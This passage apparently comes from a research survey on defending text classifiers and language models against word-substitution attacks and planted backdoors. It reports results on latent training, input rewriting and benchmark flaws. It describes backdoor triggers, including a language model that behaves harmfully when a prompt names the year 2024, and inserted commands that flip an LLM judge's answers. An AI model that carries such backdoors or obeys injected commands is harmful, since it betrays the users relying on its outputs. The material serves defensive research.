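$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g(h(x_i)+\delta_i),\,\tilde y_i\big).$$

This method then trains the model to respond properly despite the perturbation. It finds a separate shift for each prompt and usually perturbs four layers. BEEAR has a similar aim but uses one shift for all prompts.

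Sheshadri and colleagues applied latent training, in separate experiments, to prompts designed to get around a model's refusals and to planted backdoors. For Llama 3, they combined it with refusal training and word-vector perturbations. Compared with refusal training alone, the combination reduced the success rate of one automated prompt attack from 14.3% to 3.3%, and that of an attack that writes the beginning of the model's answer from 13.5% to 6.8%. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell slightly, from 63.9% to 61.3%. Because the methods were combined, the improvement cannot all be credited to latent training.

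For backdoors, they added latent training to preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They report that this made preference training much more effective when the trigger was unknown. However, it lowered the quality of answers to ordinary prompts. For one backdoored model, the average rating was 3.08 with latent training and 3.56 with preference training alone, both above the original model's 2.64.

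In one case cited with the experiments, ordinary adversarial training strengthened a backdoor that made a language model behave harmfully when a prompt gave the year as 2024. Latent training does not rely on prompts that happen to reveal the trigger, but this version still requires the defender to have some idea of the behaviour the trigger causes.

Training on unusual inputs may also disrupt a backdoor when its trigger is unknown. *MBTSAD* (2025) retrains a poisoned classifier on clean texts whose tokens have been split, then uses the retrained model to guide a second round of training. It needs 20% of the clean data but not the original weights. The paper argues that the split texts differ enough from normal ones to make the model learn more general features and lose the backdoor. Synonym swaps are designed to stay much closer to normal text.

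### Rewriting the input

A defender can also leave the classifier unchanged and rewrite each text before classifying it. In *Reformulation is All You Need*, Jiang and colleagues use GPT-4o to produce a paraphrase, a summary and a translation into another language and back. The classifier labels all three, and the majority label becomes the prediction.

SEM replaces synonyms with a common word, and this method tries to do something similar for whole texts. Ideally, the rewriting $R$ turns a text $x$ and its triggered version $T(x)$ into the same text, so that $R(T(x))=R(x)$. The classifier would then give both the same label, however sensitive it was to the trigger. The same reasoning applies to substitutions, inserted words and sentence structures, provided that the rewriting keeps the meaning and removes everything else.

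Jiang and colleagues tested both threats. To reduce cost and keep private texts off outside servers, they also trained three copies of the much smaller GPT-2 to imitate GPT-4o's rewriting. The table gives percentages for BERT on SST-2 and RoBERTa on AG News.

| Test | SST-2, no defence | SST-2, GPT-4o | SST-2, GPT-2 | AG News, no defence | AG News, GPT-4o | AG News, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
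| Clean accuracy | 91.70 | 92.06 | 88.81 | 94.58 | 92.42 | 88.81 |
| Accuracy, TextFooler | 4.69 | 79.06 | 74.01 | 17.33 | 86.28 | 81.95 |
| Accuracy, PWWS | 12.27 | 81.95 | 76.53 | 41.52 | 90.25 | 86.28 |
| ASR, "cf" | 100 | 12.27 | 12.64 | 98.92 | 9.39 | 11.19 |
| ASR, fixed sentence | 100 | 13.72 | 16.61 | 100 | 2.17 | 11.55 |
| ASR, poetic style | 78.70 | 23.47 | 35.38 | 92.06 | 50.18 | 64.62 |
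| ASR, sentence structure | 87.36 | 43.68 | 48.01 | 100 | 3.25 | 7.94 |

Of the defences tested against both threats, this one has the clearest benefit against each. It greatly reduced the effect of every attack in the table, although a poetic-style trigger still worked half the time on AG News and a sentence-structure trigger worked on more than two in five SST-2 texts. Jiang and colleagues did not test a synonym trigger, but rewriting should often disrupt one because it changes many of the words that make up the pattern.

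The loss of clean accuracy depends on the dataset. For the poisoned AG News models, rewriting with GPT-4o lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 to 5.4 points, and rewriting with GPT-2 lowered it by 5.4 to 8.7 points. On SST-2, clean accuracy rose from 91.70% to 92.06% with GPT-4o, but the percentages all match whole numbers of texts out of 277, so this rise would be a single text.

The figures for word substitutions, including GPT-4o's 79.06% on SST-2, are probably too favourable. Jiang and colleagues attacked the classifier without its defence and then rewrote the altered texts, so the attacker could not search for wording that would survive the rewriting. Such a search made a large difference in the tests of A2T, where the trained model resisted nearly all the old rewordings but often failed when TextFooler could search for new ones.

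In the same comparison, RAP left the ASR of the trigger "cf" at 92.43% on SST-2, although it had caught nearly all texts with such triggers in its original evaluation. It also reduced clean accuracy on AG News to between 16% and 26%. A detector set to reject only a few per cent of clean texts could not cause such a drop, so the settings were probably unsuitable. RAP did better than rewriting against the sentence-structure trigger on SST-2, leaving an ASR of 30.69%.

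Rewriting takes more computation than most defences on word vectors. Each input needs three texts from a large language model and three classifications, while a classifier trained with A2T or FTML needs only one classification. Jiang and colleagues report no timings. The GPT-2 copies avoid the fee for an outside service, but they still generate three texts for every input.

Using only a paraphrase would take fewer resources. In *Text Laundering*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues paraphrased text with ChatGPT, which reduced the ASR of the trigger "cf" from 100% to 2.67% on AG News with BERT but lowered clean accuracy by 3.3 points. A biblical style was harder to remove from SST-2, where the ASR was still 50.25% with BERT and 63.55% with RoBERTa. *Text Laundering* attributes this to the many sentence fragments in SST-2, whose style is difficult to change.

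Paraphrasing with a stronger language model does not always remove the trigger. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) tested backdoors in models that write code for chip design. On one of its two benchmarks, the average ASR was still 23.93% after GPT-5 paraphrased the prompts. GPT-5 sometimes kept the trigger words because they looked like part of the request, and sometimes replaced the trigger "security" with "secure" or "safe".

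Such replacements could make rewriting and synonym-robust training work against each other. Replacing "security" with "safe" may disable the trigger in an ordinary model, but it would not in a model that treats the two words as the same, because that model would respond to both.

The conflict is more direct when the defence consists only of synonym swaps. *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) proposes replacing 30% of a text's content words with random synonyms to try to change a trigger sentence. In "I have watched this movie with my friends", the main candidates are "watched", "movie" and "friends". All three would stay unchanged in about a third of texts, since $0.7^3 \approx 0.34$. In the other two thirds, a swap could disable a backdoor that needs the exact sentence. But if the classifier gives "movie" and "film" the same vector, the trigger still works after one replaces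 the other, because the classifier's input is the same.

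## Benchmarks and re-evaluations

Most of the results so far come from papers that propose a defence and choose the data, attacks and baselines used to test it. Those choices can determine which method looks best. With BERT on SST-2, PURE kept 30.4% accuracy under TextFooler, more than any of the nine baselines in its paper. On the same test, a benchmark from the same year measured 43.27% for a defence that was probably not among those nine. A benchmark tests many defences under one protocol, so it can rank methods that no single paper compares and check whether the ranking holds on other tasks.

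### Substitution defences under one protocol

Wang and Lin built that benchmark because they wanted a wider comparison than *Searching for an Effective Defender*, which covered two classification datasets. They used six datasets and attacked every text in each test set, whereas many papers attack only a sample. They tested BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and BGE-M3, a newer embedding model with 567 million parameters, against TextFooler and TextBugger. On the two commonsense datasets, SIQA and CSQA, they tested only RoBERTa, and only against TextFooler.

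Three of the defences (PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT) are adversarial training over word vectors. The others change the training loss. Flooding-X stops the loss from falling too low, and label smoothing trains the model towards, say, 90% confidence instead of 100%. Temperature scaling divides the model's scores $z_i$ by a constant $T$, here 10, before turning them into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j\exp(z_j/T)}.$$

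Wang and Lin added their own variant, TTSO++, in which $T$ rises slightly when the model is uncertain. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy (%) under TextFooler.

| Defence | SST-2 | MR | MRPC | SciTail | SIQA | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.80 | 6.75 | 6.09 | 42.80 | 57.98 | 48.24 |
| PGD | 8.79 | 6.29 | 5.28 | 43.27 | 58.39 | 48.01 |
| FreeLB | 6.43 | 5.53 | 6.38 | 44.21 | 59.01 | 48.73 |
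| TAVAT | 9.23 | 6.19 | 9.97 | 46.38 | 62.33 | 48.51 |
| Flooding-X | 5.44 | 7.79 | 4.75 | 43.32 | 57.98 | 47.42 |
| Label smoothing | 11.64 | 20.83 | 9.22 | 45.58 | 59.77 | 48.48 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 23.50 | 17.07 | 10.61 | 44.17 | 59.77 | 46.76 |
| Temperature scaling | 45.63 | 42.40 | 46.38 | 51.27 | 59.21 | 49.12 |
| TTSO++ | 48.93 | 43.39 | 50.43 | 53.23 | 63.01 | 50.89 |

TTSO++ leads on every dataset, but its margin over the best method without temperature scaling is 40 points on MRPC (paraphrases), 7 on SciTail (entailment) and less than 1 on SIQA. The ranking of the other methods varies by dataset. Adversarial label smoothing comes third on SST-2 but last on CSQA, where it does worse than no defence. Results also depend on the model. On the film reviews in MR, PGD raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 3.94% to 12.85% but lowered DeBERTa's from 9.94% to 5.35%.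 PGD also took 4 to 10 times as long to train as a model without a defence, while temperature scaling took at most 1.1 times as long.

The small differences on SIQA may reflect the attack more than the defences. TextFooler made about 16 queries per text on SIQA, compared with 89 on SST-2, and left undefended RoBERTa with 57.98% accuracy. In the tests of PURE, the same attack left BERT with 3.7% on SIQA. The models differ, but such a large gap suggests that the attacker could edit much less of the text in the RoBERTa test than in the PURE test.

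The lead may also be smaller than it looks. To be 88% confident at $T=10$, a model with two labels has to separate their scores by 20, instead of the 2 needed at $T=1$. If $T$ goes back to 1 after training, its confidence becomes 0.999999998. Deleting a word that narrows the gap to 18 leaves 0.99999998. Both numbers round to 1 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so TextFooler can't rank words by importance. Raina and colleagues, who proposed the defence, had warned that extreme confidence creates this illusion of robustness, and Wang and Lin credit temperature scaling with overcoming it. But they don't report the obvious check, an attack that rescales the scores before searching.

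The advantage of TTSO++ over plain temperature scaling is also doubtful. Its formula adds half the entropy of the prediction to $T$, so with two labels $T$ can only rise from 10 to about 10.35. The gains of 1 to 4 points in the table are reported without repeated runs and might be due to chance.

*RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared seven detectors of substitution attacks on a shared set of ready-made attacked texts from three datasets, with BERT as the victim. When 10% of clean AG News articles were flagged, a detector based on GPT-2's perplexity caught 69.5% of the texts altered by TextFooler but only 23.0% of those altered by BAE. A detector that replaces rare words with common ones caught 91.0% of PWWS's texts and 65.0% of BAE's. Testing either detector on only one attack could therefore give a misleading result.

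In its developers' own tests, RTD-Guard caught between 96.3% and 100% of the attacked texts in each of the twelve combinations of dataset and attack. It uses ELECTRA, a language model trained to spot words that another model has swapped in. RTD-Guard masks the five words that ELECTRA rates most likely to be replacements and flags the text if the classifier's confidence then changes sharply.

### How researchers test backdoor defences

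Cui and colleagues published a benchmark for text backdoors, *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, in 2022. They separated attackers by whether they release a poisoned dataset, a pre-trained model or a finished classifier, because the defender's options differ in each case. They also measured whether triggered texts stay grammatical and keep their meaning, which the attack success rate (ASR) does not capture. In 2026, *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* still cites their toolkit, OpenBackdoor, as the unified benchmark. But a shared toolkit can also spread errors. In tests with OpenBackdoor's version of RAP, the detector missed at least 97.1% of texts with rare-word triggers, although it had caught nearly all such texts in the original experiments.

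Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a "systematisation of knowledge", examined the testing itself. They read 183 papers on backdoor defences from nine security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025, and found these gaps:

- More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which contain tiny images. About 20% of the papers used the much harder ImageNet-1K.
- About 58% considered an attacker who knows the defence.
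- Fewer than half reported clean accuracy, without which a reader can't tell whether the defence ruined the model.
- About 5% reported running time.
- Of the five attacks that the papers used most, the newest dates from 2021.

Abad and colleagues then ran over 3,000 experiments with 16 defences and five attacks, all on images. Results from one dataset often did not hold on another. On ImageNet-1K, Metasift, which picks out clean training data, cut the ASR to 1% or less with clean accuracy of roughly 66% to 80%, while every other defence either left the backdoor working or made the model nearly useless. Yet on CIFAR-100, Metasift's average clean accuracy was at most 12.6%, even without poisoned data. When they repeated one experiment ten times, the ASR varied widely for more than half the defences.

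It is harder to say how far this overturns published results. Abad and colleagues write that the drops contradict published claims, but they mostly compare one setting with another, not each defence's published figure with a new one. They also left every defence at its default settings, and admit that this probably made several look worse than they could be. The study is only an indirect guide for text because it leaves out the computational linguistics conferences, where RAP and ONION appeared.

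BackdoorBench, a popular benchmark for image classifiers, normally lowers the learning rate during training, but for three of its sixteen attacks the first reduction is due only when training ends. The poisoned models therefore start out less accurate than they should be, and defences that involve fine-tuning raise their clean accuracy and seem to repair them without any loss. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) showed this by running the same defences on control models, trained the same way but with at most ten poisoned images and no working backdoor. In one set of tests, three such defences raised the control models' accuracy by an average of 1.84 points, but lowered it by 0.78 points with the usual learning-rate schedule. Two of the 48 defence papers that Xu and colleagues read use the affected results to claim that a defence doesn't reduce accuracy.

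A clean twin would be useful for text as well. For example, applying BEEAR to a clean model could show whether the repair improves conversation scores or only undoes damage from the attack.

### Swaps that change the meaning

Accuracy under attack is meaningful only if the attack leaves the correct label unchanged. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a film review in which TextFooler replaced "compelling" with "unconvincing", so that the film "proves quite unconvincing as an intense, brooding character study". A classifier that correctly changes its prediction to "negative" is marked wrong, while one that still predicts "positive" is counted as robust.

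Word substitution attacks often change a text's meaning or introduce grammatical errors. In *BERT is Robust!* (2021), crowd workers rated swaps from several attacks and tended to disagree that the new word preserved the meaning, whether or not they saw the context. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, found that 38% of the changes made by two leading attacks introduced grammatical errors. When they tightened the attacks' limits to match human judgement, the success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points.

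The attacks filter candidate substitutions by the similarity of word or sentence vectors, but Chiang and Lee found that neither filter reliably excludes invalid ones.

Whether a swap is valid also depends on the task. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) gives examples from three attacks. One attack changed "Wednesday" to "Thursday" in a news article, which makes the article false but doesn't change its topic, so the label is still correct. Another changed a "powerful" piece of film-making to a "short" one, which removes the praise that the label depends on.

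These findings imply that undefended classifiers are less fragile than their accuracies under attack suggest, and that part of a defence's measured gain may come from making the classifier ignore differences that matter.

### Synonym lists that the defender already has

Many tests give the defender the attacker's list of synonyms, and Bouri and colleagues define the attack by the same list that their guarantee covers. Accuracy under attack can fall sharply when the defender's list differs from the attacker's, as the earlier results for DNE and ASCC on AG News showed.

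Wang and Lin argue that defenders should not rely on knowing how the attacker finds synonyms, so they benchmark only defences that need no synonym list. The argument is sound, but the restriction leaves out DNE, ASCC, SEM and FTML, which have some of the highest published accuracies under attack. A better test would include these defences and give the attacker a synonym list they had not been trained on.

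### Budgets, triggers and thresholds

Limits on the number of queries can change which attack looks strongest, and so how robust a model appears. In tests by Singh and colleagues, their genetic attack cut BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 84.2% to 19.5%, while BAE cut it to 36.5% and A2T's attack to 59.8%. The genetic attack needed an average of 133 queries per text, compared with 63 for BAE and 18 for A2T's attack. A service that limited users to 20 queries would mostly stop the genetic attack, the strongest of the three.

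But a low query count can also be misleading. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the accuracy of BERT classifiers on entailment tasks to about 2% within 20 queries per text, but that count excludes the queries used to train the attacker on the same classifiers. The attack also makes changes that no synonym defence covers, such as replacing a full stop with the letter "g".

For backdoors, the choice of trigger has a similar effect. *BadLLM-TG* (2026), a defence that uses a language model to generate possible triggers, left an attack success rate (ASR) of 7.78% for inserted sentences, 11.25% for styles, 18.51% for inserted words and 29.14% for sentence structures. A paper that tested only one type could have reported either near success or partial failure, depending on the type. Rare words were harder to remove here than sentences or styles, so they are not always the easiest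 case.

Tests with ready-made attacks also don't measure how well a defence works against an attacker who knows about it. The attacked texts in the comparison of detectors predate RTD-Guard, so none was built to evade it. An attacker could also run ELECTRA and keep only the replacements that it rates as natural. The adaptive attack on RAP shows how much such knowledge can change a result.

A threshold is more reliable when it is set using more clean texts. Suppose a defender with 100 clean texts sets RAP's threshold at the smallest drop among them, aiming for a false rejection rate of 1%. The chance that the true rate is above 3% is $0.97^{100}$, or about 5%. With 1,000 clean texts and the threshold at the tenth smallest drop, a true rate above 3% is very unlikely.

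Repairs also depend on how much clean data the defender has. In image tests by Xu and colleagues, fine-pruning lowered the accuracy of an unpoisoned counterpart model by 3.79 points with 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points with all of it.

Even an accurate threshold can be impractical. If 10 of 10,000 incoming texts are attacks and a detector flags 10% of clean texts, it raises about 999 false alarms and catches at most 10 attacks.

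### Are current classifiers harder to fool?

Larger models of BERT's type have not been more robust than smaller ones. Without a defence, the four models Wang and Lin tested on SST-2 had between 6.59% and 8.57% accuracy under TextFooler. The largest, BGE-M3, did no better than BERT, which has a fifth as many parameters.

Larger language models now do much of the work of text classification, and some return a decision instead of text: a probability, one of several options or a level on a scale. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked Jev, the best-known model of this kind, in *JevAdvBench*, using 862 questions and twelve kinds of change to the request. They counted an attack only if Jev had answered correctly before the change and the right answer had stayed the same. They then sent the altered texts to eight open models without searching for new attacks on each one, so those models' figures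 are lower bounds. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions that became wrong.

| Change to the input | Jev | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym swaps | 9.1 | 3.2–10.4 |
| Paraphrase of one sentence | 8.0 | 5.3–13.6 |
| Character edits | 24.1 | 6.7–12.7 |
| Flawed argument for a wrong answer | 77.2 | 55.0–96.0 |
| Command to give a chosen answer | 92.0 | 52.8–89.7 |

Jev was asked what a direct answer to "How many disposable virtual cards can I make per day?" must contain. When "how" was changed to "in what manner", Jev still answered "limit", with full confidence. Adding an argument that the number of cards depends on the account balance changed the answer to "balance", with a confidence of at least 0.96.

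Synonym swaps succeeded 9.1% of the time against Jev, compared with about 93% for TextFooler against BERT on SST-2. Part of the gap comes from stricter counting, since the rate for Jev was 27.5% before Hu and colleagues removed edits that changed the right answer. They may have removed too many, because they applied their strictest criteria only to altered texts that had fooled a model, which lowers the rate. The questions may also be easy for Jev, since most of the reference answers were originally its own consistent answers, which other language models then checked.

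Even so, 27.5% is far below 93%, and larger models have probably made synonym swaps a smaller problem, though they have not removed it. *CluCERT* (2025) gives an example in which replacing "thoughtful" with "polite" can change a large language model's judgement of sentiment. Robustness also does not rise steadily with size. Swaps fooled one open model with four billion parameters 3.2% of the time and another with nine billion 8.9% of the time.

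The larger weakness is now to inserted text that argues for an answer. Training on word swaps is unlikely to fix this, since such training did little against injected text in Tamber and colleagues' tests.

### Separate benchmarks for the two threats

No published benchmark for text appears to cover both substitution attacks and backdoors. Wang and Lin test no poisoned models, OpenBackdoor is built around poisoned models, and Hu and colleagues exclude attacks on training. The only direct comparisons come from the few individual studies that test both threats. The two fields also use different software, and the substitution tests above mostly rely on the TextAttack library.

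As a result, most defences have been tested against only substitution attacks or only backdoors. Temperature scaling leads the substitution benchmark, but that benchmark does not measure its effect on backdoors. Training at a high temperature on poisoned data might make the model extremely confident about triggered texts, which could affect any detector that relies on probabilities, including RAP.

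A joint benchmark would also be informative for RTD-Guard, which might catch rare-word backdoors as well as word substitutions. ELECTRA should flag an inserted "cf" as out of place, and masking it would disable the trigger and sharply change the classifier's confidence. A style trigger would probably survive the masking of five words. RTD-Guard looks for a large change in confidence because it tries to remove the trigger, while RAP looks for a small change because it leaves the trigger in place.
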